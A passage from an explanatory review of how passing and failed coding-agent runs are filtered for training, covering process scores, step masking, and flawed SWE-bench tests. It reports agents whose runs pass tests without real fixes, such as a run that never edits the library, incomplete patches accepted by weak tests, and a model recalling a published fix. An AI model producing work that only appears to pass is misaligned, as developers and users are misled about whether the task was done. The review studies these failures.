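|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A quick fix, with no check afterwards | 3.2 | 0 | 100% |
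| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated attempts until one worked | 35.6 | 19.6 | 40% |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that the tests accepted | 12.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long, unfocused searching | 50.4 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sensible solution unlike the reference | 15.5 | 0.7 | 13% |

The brute-force runs fit the argument best, because more than half of their steps were wasted. A student trained on them would see many examples of trying again without a plan. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 short unverified runs, and its reasoning in them may have been sound. Training on these runs would still teach a student to skip the check, which is a bad habit even if the fix was right.

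The incomplete fixes give some support to people who favour better tests. According to the paper, these runs passed because the tests didn't cover what was missing. If that is right, stricter tests would remove a third of the Lucky Passes without anyone rating the process. But the main evidence that the fixes are incomplete is their low overlap with the reference, about 17% on average, which is weaker than a failed test.

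In one example, the task was to fix a bug in Requests, a Python library for web requests. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's source, yet the run counts as a pass. The paper also lists a passing run by GPT-4.1 on the same task as having no edit. Either the logs are incomplete or the tests accept the unrepaired code. Either way, these runs are poor demonstrations of how to fix a bug, and their low scores of 32 and 22 would keep them out of a training set. A run by GPT-4o on this task scored 88 after it fixed the faulty line, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change.

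The Lucky Pass rate varies widely between models. It was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (one run out of 196) and 23.2% for GPT-4.1 (26 out of 112). A filter at this cut-off would therefore remove almost nothing from a training set of Opus 4.5's passing runs, but nearly a quarter of a set from GPT-4.1. A high pass rate doesn't guarantee a low Lucky Pass rate. Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of its passing runs were Lucky Passes, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4o, which solved only 34.9%.

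Lucky Passes are also unevenly spread across tasks. Ten of the 47 tasks account for 63% of them, and the Requests task alone produced 16.

### How far to trust the Lucky Pass rate

AgentLens rates the model's actions without checking whether its reasoning is correct. It records details of each step, such as the tool, the file and the lines affected, and classifies thinking steps as orchestration whether or not their claims are true. In the leap-year example, the lucky run's reasoning includes the false claim that century years are never leap years, but the model then gives the correct code from memory. If that run has the same actions as the sound run, it gets the same score. A lucky run can therefore be rated Solid or even Ideal, and a run rated Lucky Pass can have sound reasoning.

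Of the score's 100 points, 65 depend on the reference, which consists of runs that passed, including some Lucky Passes. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references without Lucky Passes, the Lucky Pass rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. (The starting figure is 8.3% instead of 10.7% because this check used references that left out runs by the model being assessed.) The overall finding holds, but the rate changes by a couple of percentage points depending on which runs go into the reference.

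A reference of five runs can also miss good solutions. The paper describes 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid alternatives, and without them the rate falls to 9.4%. In one of the 15, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and checked the result, which is what a developer would want a student to learn. The run scored 37 because few of its steps matched the reference. Selecting by this score would favour the usual way of solving each task and make the training set less varied.

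Coherence has a similar weakness, because its formula doesn't account for the reason behind a move. Going from verification back to exploration counts as a backward move, even though rereading the code after a failed test is often sensible.

The cut-off of 47 is partly a convention. The researchers had a second scoring formula, which combines four measures with different weights. They chose the weights on 278 other runs to separate passing runs from failing ones, and the best dividing line was 46.4. They rounded this up to 47 and applied it to $q$, a different formula. The cut-off therefore does not show that a run scoring 46 is a bad demonstration and one scoring 48 is a good one. The researchers describe the cut-off of 70 as a reporting convention.

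The biggest problem with using these tiers as a training filter is that Ideal runs contain many of the same habits. Blind retries appeared in 44.5% of Ideal runs and 39.3% of Lucky Passes. What the paper calls regression loops appeared in 47.6% of Ideal runs and only 18.0% of Lucky Passes. Sahoo and colleagues say that Ideal runs are longer and more thorough, so there is more room for such patterns. Retries did waste far fewer steps in Ideal runs, 2.7 per instance compared with 11.4.

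The method runs on an ordinary computer without calling a language model, but it needs several passing runs on each task. The researchers had to leave out 13 of their 60 tasks because those tasks had too few passing runs. In self-training, the hardest tasks may have only one or two.

Sahoo and colleagues did not train a model on the runs they rated. They propose fine-tuning two copies of the same model on equally large sets of passing runs, one set selected by quality and the other at random, and then testing both copies on new tasks.

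### A training test with ClawTrack

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, ran an experiment of this kind at the Chinese company Meituan, mostly on tasks other than coding. ClawTrack is a benchmark of 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel, law and office work, and fewer than a third involve coding. It gives each run a task score for the result and a process score for how the model worked.

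For the process score, Claude Opus 4.8 rates every turn from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the turn serves the goal ($g$), how efficient it is ($e$), how well it uses the available information ($i$) and whether it checks results ($v$). A written guide for each task describes what earns a high or low rating. The score for a turn is

$$s=g\,(0.4e+0.4i+0.2v),$$

and the process score is the average over all turns. Because $g$ multiplies everything else, a turn that doesn't serve the goal scores zero however efficient it is.

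In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a paper and calculate a volume from it. It got the right answer in six turns but opened an irrelevant page in the third. That turn scored only 0.066 ($g=0.3$, $e=0.1$, $i=0.2$, $v=0.5$), which lowered the run's average from about 0.78 to 0.66.

Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on three other benchmarks. A run qualified if its outcome was correct and its process score was at least 0.65. About 7,200 did, and they trained on the 5,000 with the highest scores, so the actual cut-off was probably higher than 0.65. For comparison, they also trained on 5,000 runs chosen at random from those with correct outcomes. The students were three Qwen3 models, which makes this distillation. The table shows their average task scores on 229 ClawTrack tasks.

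| Student | Before training | Random correct runs | Correct runs with the best process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| 80 billion parameters | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

At all three sizes, training on random correct runs raised the task score by 0.04 to 0.05, while training on the same number of the best-rated correct runs raised it by about 0.13, nearly three times as much. This is good evidence that some correct runs are more useful for training than others, and that a process score can identify the more useful ones.

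The paper puts more emphasis on another measure, Pass@3, which rose by 10 to 19 compared with random selection. But a run passes only if it also has a process score of at least 0.60, so students trained on highly rated runs could gain on this measure just by working in the style that earns high ratings. The task score avoids this problem, although a language model still helps judge the results.

It is less clear that better reasoning caused the gain. The best-rated runs may come more often from one of the three teachers or from one type of task, and they may be shorter. Wu and colleagues don't describe matching the two training sets on teacher, task type or length. They also adapted half of ClawTrack's tasks from sources that include WildClawBench, one of the benchmarks that supplied training runs. If some tasks overlap and the filter favoured runs from WildClawBench, part of the gain would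 come from training on tasks that are also in the test.

Another drawback of selecting by the average is that it allows more bad turns in longer runs. In the six-turn example, a second turn as bad as the third would lower the process score to 0.58, and the rule would discard the run. But a 50-turn run could contain ten such turns and still score 0.65 if the other 40 scored 0.8. Long runs are common in software work, so this rule could let much wasted effort into a training set for code.

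Rating the runs is practical because the grader reads about 51,000 tokens per run, compared with about 238,000 that the agent reads while doing the task.

### Critics and checks outside code

A language model can also judge the reasoning trace directly. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model that interprets images for robots, describes such a filter. The developers first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. They then used the improved model to generate four new runs per question and filtered these in three ways, rather than train directly on the runs from the reinforcement learning stage, because those mix correct and spurious reasoning.

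The developers kept only runs whose final answer was correct. A language-model critic then scored each run's reasoning for logic, repetition and whether the steps matched the image, and the developers rejected low-quality or shortcut reasoning. Finally, they favoured questions on which the remaining runs agreed, treating agreement as a sign that the answer was not a lucky guess. They used the resulting million or so examples to retrain an earlier version of the model, which is close to self-training.

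Agreement between runs is an unreliable sign of good reasoning because the runs can share a flaw, as they could under the majority rule in *rStar-Coder*. Selecting for agreement also favours easy questions, where a correctness filter is least able to separate good reasoning from bad. The benchmark scores in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* were measured after all the training stages, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

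All these filters accept or reject a whole run, so the bad steps in an accepted run still go into training. Developers could instead mask redundant steps, as they already do with tool output. The student would still get those steps as context but wouldn't be trained to write them. This would suit the Django run, where developers could mask the last 57 steps and still train on the fix and the tests.

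Masking requires finding the redundant steps, which a pass/fail check can't do. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to operate a desktop computer from screenshots, another non-coding task. For each task, a program inspects the computer's final state and returns only success or failure.

Xue and colleagues used a second judge, a reward model, to look for faults in these checking programs while building their tasks. They compared the pass rates from the two and inspected a sample of the tasks where the rates differed sharply. When a checking program turned out to be wrong, they improved the procedure that wrote it. A disagreement between a test and another judge can therefore reveal a faulty test as well as a badly reasoned run, and a developer who only discards the run would miss the chance to fix the test.

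## The case that failed runs are worth keeping too

The test gate discards a whole run even if only one line is wrong, as in the leap-year run with the mistake in its last condition. It discards more useful work on software tasks, because a failed run may contain dozens of steps in which the model found the right files, read them and reproduced the bug.

People who want to keep failed runs think that a run's final result is a poor guide to what a model can learn from the steps before it. They also point out that hard tasks produce more failures, so removing failures leaves mostly easy tasks. Discarding runs also wastes money. Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains note that the SWE-smith project discarded about 61% of its runs before training, and *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a SWE-smith run at about $0.52.

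### Failed runs and harder problems

*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports a surprising result in favour of failed runs. The researchers distilled the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training Qwen on R1's solutions to competition problems. Tests were available for 445,618 of the solutions. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen on all of these, one on the 151,251 that passed, and one on an equal number that failed every test.

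| Training runs | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

On LiveCodeBench, the student trained on failed runs beat the one trained on passing runs by 5.3 points, or about 15 of the 279 problems. On CodeContests the difference was only 0.2 points.

When Ahmad and colleagues looked into this, they found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. The passing set has many solutions to easy problems, which DeepSeek-R1 often solves, and none to the problems it never solved. The two sets therefore differ in difficulty as well as correctness. They probably differ in length too, because DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer traces on hard problems. The result suggests that any harm from the wrong code was smaller than the benefit of harder problems and longer traces. It doesn't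 show that wrong code is better training material than right code.

A cleaner experiment would use only problems with both passing and failing runs, and put equal numbers from each problem into the two sets. That would still leave out the problems no run solves, where the choice is between a failed run and nothing. The *rStar-Coder* researchers kept all 16 attempts at such problems. Ahmad and colleagues had already removed responses without a reasoning trace and code that didn't parse, so even their failed runs had some reasoning and valid syntax.

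Separate evidence suggests that harder tasks make better training data. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, a report on the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 10,000 runs by a stronger model. When they chose the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest answers, the trained model averaged 17.4% on three agent benchmarks, compared with 14.1% for randomly chosen tasks. Choosing the tasks with the shortest answers also beat random choice, at 16.0%, so difficulty can't explain the whole gain.

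If a gate does harm mainly by removing hard problems, it should do less harm when the remaining tasks are still hard. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this. The researchers, a different group from ClawTrack's, had Qwen3.7-Max attempt software tasks. They then trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B either on all of those runs or only on the ones that passed tests written by another agent. On its first attempt, Qwen3.7-Max solved 72.3% of the simpler tasks, which involved one codebase, and 49.2% of the harder ones, which required it to study one codebase and add a missing feature to another.

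| Tasks | All runs | Only runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One codebase | 56.0 (35,100 runs) | 56.4 (25,400 runs) |
| Two codebases | 53.2 (7,100 runs) | 55.4 (3,500 runs) |

The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The student scored 46.2% before training. On the harder tasks, the researchers discarded half the runs and the score rose by 2.2 points. They conclude that filtering matters more when tasks are hard.

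The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because scores varied by 2.1 to 3.3 points between repeated evaluations. If those figures are standard deviations over the six evaluations, the 2.2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. Still, the failed runs didn't visibly help in either comparison, and training took less compute without them.

### Good steps in failed runs

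Slinko and colleagues read 20 failed runs from SWE-smith and judged that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. The rest were useful exploration or harmless commands. Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, tries to keep the useful steps without teaching the model the mistakes.

A language model acting as a critic reads a whole failed run once and labels each step "good", "unnecessary", "mistake" or "recover", which means that the step corrects an earlier error. Training then leaves only the mistakes out of the loss. If $a_k$ is step $k$ and $h_k$ is everything before it, fine-tuning on one run maximises

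$$\sum_k w_k\,\log p_\theta(a_k\mid x,h_k),\qquad w_k=\begin{cases}0&\text{if step }k\text{ is a mistake}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The test gate, by contrast, gives every step in a run the same weight.

A masked mistake remains in the history $h_k$ of the steps after it, so the student can still learn how the teacher recovered. Slinko and colleagues considered deleting the mistakes, but this would produce histories that never happened. They also considered stopping at the first mistake, which would lose any good steps that follow.

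The method keeps unnecessary steps in the loss, so the student still learns to open irrelevant files. It would do little about wasteful runs like the 100-step Django run in AgentLens.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on runs by a stronger model and tested it on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The results are averages over seven repeats.

| Training runs | Resolved rate |
|---|---|
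| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failed and 5,000 passing | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 passing | 30.9% |
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed, mistakes masked | 32.2% |

Training on failed runs raised the resolved rate by 20.7 points, compared with 23.9 for passing runs. So most of what the student learned did not depend on the teacher succeeding. Slinko and colleagues think the student picked up better ways of reasoning, understanding tasks and using tools.

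But in the same experiment, adding failed runs unchanged to the passing runs doubled the training set and lowered the resolved rate from 30.9% to 28.5%. Adding them with the mistakes masked raised it to 32.2%, a gain of 1.3 points over passing runs alone, or six or seven tasks. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since none of the six experiments used 10,000 passing runs. This may not matter to a developer who has no more passing runs, because the failed ones already exist and labelling them takes one call to the critic per run.

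The method also depends on how strict the critic is, because a lenient critic leaves harmful steps in the loss and a strict one masks useful steps. Slinko and colleagues say that developers need to adjust the strictness for each dataset.

Wu and colleagues kept some failures without using a critic to label steps. In part of their data, a simulated user asks for a series of changes, and tests check the code after each round. If a round fails, the simulated user complains about what went wrong and the model tries again. They cut off failed rounds at the end of a session but kept those the model later repaired. Of the 3,079 sessions they kept, 69.6% contain such a repair. This method works only if the model gets another chance after failing, whereas masking also works on runs that never recover.

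### Choosing runs without tests

Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, go further and replace tests with a comparison between two attempts at the same change. They want to train on any codebase, including ones with few or no tests. Their procedure has four steps:

1. They tell a teacher model that a randomly chosen function has a certain type of problem, drawn from a list of 51. The prompt is deliberately vague, and the model changes the code as it sees fit. The result is the reference patch, $P_1$.
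2. The same model writes a description of its change in the style of a pull request, which is a proposal to change a project's code.
3. The model starts again from the original code with only this description and tries to reproduce the change. This gives a second patch, $P_2$.
4. A program calculates the share of lines in the first patch that also appear in the second:

$$r=\frac{|P_2\cap P_1|}{|P_1|}.$$

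If the reference patch has ten lines and the second patch contains six of them, $r=0.6$ regardless of how many other lines the second patch has. Shen and colleagues call a run "hard-verified" if $r=1$, "soft-verified" if $r$ is between 0 and 1, and "unverified" if $r=0$.

Agreement with the reference doesn't show that code is correct, because nobody tests the reference patch. The teacher only judges whether its change fits the prompt, and it rejects about 2% of its attempts. The measure can also miss correct code. Suppose the reference contains the leap-year rule from earlier and the second patch has

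`year % 400 == 0 or (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0)`

The two lines always give the same result, but they don't match as text, so this line adds nothing to $r$.

Shen and colleagues accept this because they think a run is valuable for the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting an instruction and finding the relevant code, even if the patch isn't fully correct. Their 32-billion-parameter student resolved 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They argue that stricter verification has minimal effect at the scales they tested.

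The statistics don't establish that. A Kruskal–Wallis test across four levels of strictness gave H(3) = 7.19, p = .066. This test ranks all the results together and checks whether some levels rank higher than chance would explain. The p-value means that if strictness made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear in about 6.6% of such experiments. That narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off, but it doesn't show that strictness makes no difference.

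The reported effect size of .52 is large. A common formula for it is

$$\eta^2=\frac{H-k+1}{n-k},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $n$ the number of results. With four groups, a value of .52 fits 12 results, or three per group. On that reading, roughly half the variation in ranks goes with the level of strictness. With only 12 results, $H$ must reach about 7.81 to be significant, which requires an effect size of about .60. The experiment would therefore have called any smaller effect "not significant".

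To show that the levels are equivalent, the researchers would need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example two points in the resolved rate. They would then need enough results for the whole confidence interval to lie inside that margin.

Raoof and colleagues also built a successful dataset without describing a requirement that runs pass tests. They compared three rules, which removed runs with fewer than five turns, runs that ran out of time, and runs by subagents (helper agents that handle part of a task), respectively. The five-turn rule worked best. Because longer runs contain more text, the researchers repeated the comparison with about 145 million tokens in each training set. The student averaged 18.0% with the five-turn rule and 14.5% with randomly chosen runs.

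They then applied the five-turn rule to a set of 100,000 runs. Training on these raised Qwen3-32B's average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. A developer can evidently build a strong training set without selecting for success, but none of the three rules requires runs to pass tests, so the result doesn't show whether adding that requirement would have helped.

In their comparison of teachers, GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of five models at solving the benchmark tasks, but students learned least from its runs, averaging 11.9% compared with 18.2% for those trained on runs by GLM-4.7. This suggests that success isn't the main thing that makes a run useful for training.

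### Runs by a teacher and runs by the model itself

All these experiments used distillation, which gives failed runs an advantage that they don't have in self-training. Suppose a developer keeps every run, so that $R=1$ whether or not the code passes. If the runs come from the model itself, the gradient from the first section becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big|_{\theta_0}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_\tau p_{\theta_0}(\tau\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big|_{\theta_0}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big|_{\theta_0}=0,$$

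because the probabilities of all possible runs always add up to 1. The model is imitating what it already does, so on average the first update changes nothing, and any improvement has to come from selection. If the runs come from a teacher with distribution $q$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_\tau q(\tau\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x),$$

which is generally not zero. It pulls the student towards the teacher even without any selection.

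In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) ran a self-training experiment that fits this prediction. As a control, they trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on five of its own solutions per problem, right or wrong. On three Python benchmarks, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts changed by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points.

Their method, DRY-SFT, also keeps every solution but makes the five more varied. The model sees its earlier solutions to a problem and has to write a different one. The researchers remove the earlier solutions from the prompt before training, so the model learns to produce varied solutions from the problem alone. The training runs no longer follow the model's usual distribution, so the argument for a zero gradient doesn't apply.

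| Benchmark | One attempt, before and after | Best of 100 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% |

The gains also appeared on problems the researchers had held out of training. They report that removing wrong solutions before training made relatively little difference to how many problems the model could solve in many attempts. So unfiltered self-training can help a developer who generates many programs and has tests to choose among them. But the training made the model worse when it had only one attempt, which is how benchmarks usually measure the resolved rate. The drop was largest on DS-1000, where most of the model's own solutions are wrong. Training on those wrong solutions may have caused the drop, but the added variety could also be responsible.

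The self-training experiment in *daVinci-Agency* had a much worse outcome. Training GLM-4.6 on its own unfiltered runs roughly halved its average score, while training it on filtered ones raised the score slightly. GLM-4.6 also did the filtering. It was given the task, the patch that the project's developers had used, and the new patch, and it scored from 0 to 1 whether the two patches had the same effect. A run needed at least 0.8 to pass, and GLM-4.6 could give feedback for up to three rounds of revision. This filter checked the final code without running it and did not examine the reasoning, although the paper credits it with keeping valid reasoning. The experiment is therefore no evidence for process scores either.

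The filter mostly prevented damage. On SWE-bench Verified, the score fell from 0.608 to 0.090 without the filter and rose to 0.618 with it. The rise in the overall average came from one benchmark of scientific coding problems, and the average of the other four fell from 0.491 to 0.485.

Such a large collapse is surprising if the model was only imitating its usual behaviour. The tasks were chains of changes in which the model had to build on its own earlier code, so errors could accumulate. The rejected runs may also have included many that repeated the same steps or stopped before finishing. The experiment can't separate these causes from the effect of wrong code, and the two training sets may also have differed in their rounds of feedback.

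The disagreement over failed runs therefore partly reflects the difference between distillation and self-training, but the quality of the teacher also matters. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 public runs by other agents, and its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. When they had the stronger Qwen3.7-Max attempt tasks recovered from those runs and trained on the same number of its attempts, without filtering them by test results, the score rose to 52.1%.

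The SWE-smith data also had opposite effects on two students. Slinko and colleagues used it to raise one model from 7.0% to around 30%. In *daVinci-Agency*, training on 66,000 SWE-smith runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered GLM-4.6 from 60.8% to 40.4% on the same benchmark. Failed runs are most likely to help when the teacher is much better than the student, because even the teacher's failed attempts show better habits than the student has.

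## What a passed test shows about the code and the reasoning

The better the test suite, the more reliably a pass identifies correct code. But even a perfect suite can't always separate sound reasoning from unsound.

### Why no test suite can check the reasoning

The argument is short:

1. The verdict depends only on the final code, because the tests never read the reasoning trace.
2. Two runs that end in identical code therefore get the same verdict from every possible suite.
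3. A sound run and a lucky run can end in identical code, as two of the leap-year runs did.
4. So no suite can keep every sound run and discard every lucky one.

In symbols, let $c$ be the final code and $V(c)$ the verdict. Since $c$ determines $V(c)$,

$$\Pr(\text{sound}\mid c,\,V(c))=\Pr(\text{sound}\mid c).$$

For anyone who already knows exactly what the code is, the verdict adds no information about the reasoning. (A test that sometimes fails at random could give identical code different verdicts, but only by chance.)

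The argument does not show how often lucky runs end in correct code. If correct code nearly always comes from sound reasoning, few lucky runs would pass a perfect test suite. A pass can also be evidence of sound reasoning on average, since sound runs may pass more often than others, as the earlier odds calculation assumed. The argument also covers only the test result for a run's own code, so a developer might still learn something from other runs.

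### Wrong code that passes

Researchers in automatic bug fixing have dealt with false passes for more than a decade. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the software should do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one early audit, researchers reran old patches and found that some passed the tests but broke the program. Some of the patches changed the PHP interpreter, and the test setup used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results.

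The same problem affects tests for language models. In 2023, EvalPlus expanded the tests for the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues had used to evaluate Codex about 80-fold, and showed that the original tests were insufficient.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined passing patches by three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model try to write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches.

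A difference in behaviour isn't always a mistake. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 of them certainly wrong. From this, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. According to Wu and colleagues, four of the other patches were correct and 51 were uncertain. If all 51 were wrong, the estimate would rise to around 30%.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, a faulty check rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers repaired the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The agent's patch therefore accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which the library should reject.

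Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found more false passes by adding tests. They had GPT-5 write tests for the code around each fix. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches by the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, and the leading agent's resolved rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

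Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests required details of the developers' patch. They corrected those tests before counting rejections. Nearly a quarter of the rejections come from those 53 tasks. Without them, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. AgentLens also reported incomplete fixes in passing runs.

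The number of false passes an audit finds depends heavily on its method. UTBoost, an earlier project that also used a language model to add tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger code changes, the strengthened tests lowered resolved rates by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

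Project maintainers judge code on more than correctness. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, without telling them who had written the code. METR found that the maintainers would not merge about half of the requests that had passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistent reviewing, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged.

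That half includes working code that maintainers rejected for poor style or for ignoring project conventions, so it is not a false-pass rate. The models also had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Still, a student model trained on passing runs would learn those style faults too.

### Right code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code, so filtering by test results can discard runs that a developer would want to keep. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

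That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model kept failing, and those are more likely to have tests that reject correct code. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

Among the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name. A correct fix that calls the function something else fails as soon as the tests start. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

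METR found fewer false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected valid patches on one issue. The two results are compatible because METR did not restrict its check to tasks that a model kept failing. Its estimate is also imprecise because it covers only 27 issues.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall share at about 30%.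 That share includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, so it is not a false-fail rate.

Tests that are too strict can also favour memory over reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that worked only from the description would probably have failed. Training sets built from public projects could have the same problem, and filtering by test results would then select runs in which the model remembered the published fix.

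### How test errors change the training set

Bayes' rule shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs with correct code, $f$ the false-pass rate (the share of wrong code that passes) and $g$ the false-fail rate (the share of correct code that fails). The share of wrong code among the kept runs is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi(1-g)}.$$

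Suppose a model produces 1,000 runs, of which 400 have correct code. If 15% of the wrong code passes the tests and 10% of the correct code fails, the training set will contain 360 runs with correct code and 90 with wrong code, so 20% of its runs will have wrong code. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to the share that Yu and colleagues found among leaderboard patches. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

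| | Correct before selection | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Correct runs kept | Wrong runs kept | Wrong share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 40% | 15% | 10% | 360 | 90 | 20% |
| Stronger suite | 40% | 5% | 10% | 360 | 30 | 8% |
| Stronger but too strict | 40% | 5% | 30% | 280 | 30 | 10% |
| Original suite, hard tasks | 10% | 15% | 10% | 90 | 135 | 60% |
| Stronger suite, hard tasks | 10% | 5% | 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |

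The stronger suite removes two-thirds of the wrong runs. If it also rejects more correct code, the developer loses 80 correct runs, and wrong runs make up a slightly larger share of what remains than they otherwise would.

Task difficulty matters even more. When only 10% of the code is correct, the original suite produces a training set that is mostly wrong. To bring the share of wrong code back to 20%, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 15% to 2.5%. Wrong code may pass less often on hard tasks, which would help, but the SWE-bench Pro results suggest that developers shouldn't count on hard tasks having better tests.

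### Whether better tests train better models

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, measured how the choice of tests affects the trained model. They distilled DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the solutions and, by default, the tests, into Command 7B, a base model from Cohere. Most versions of the training set contained 70,000 selected solutions, and every version also included 70,000 examples of publicly available code. The researchers compared the trained models by pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt.

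In the simplest version, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests from the problem alone. Also giving it a solution and asking it to target edge cases raised the student's pass@1 by about three points. Giving it several solutions and asking for tests that at least one of them would fail added another point.

Using more tests of the same kind didn't always help. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one added about three points, but requiring three or four made the student worse. The stricter rules removed more of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, a training set with more hard problems beat one with more easy ones by six points, even though solutions needed to pass only 60% of their tests.

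Gureja and colleagues also relaxed the rule that a solution must pass every test. In most programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests gave better results. They also tried having GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose solutions without running them, which worked about as well as the edge-case tests. They report gains of two to four points from looser thresholds or from these judges. But looser thresholds only helped when the tests were good. On one difficult benchmark, accepting solutions that passed 70% of their tests raised the score by a point with the edge-case tests but lowered it by half a point with the simplest ones.

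Faults in the generated tests probably explain part of this. The researchers had human experts review the simplest tests for 300 solutions and write their own tests. The experts judged only 21% of the generated tests correct and complete, while 53.6% were correct but missed cases. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior experts. This is a high rate of disagreement, although the junior experts' tests could miss mistakes too.

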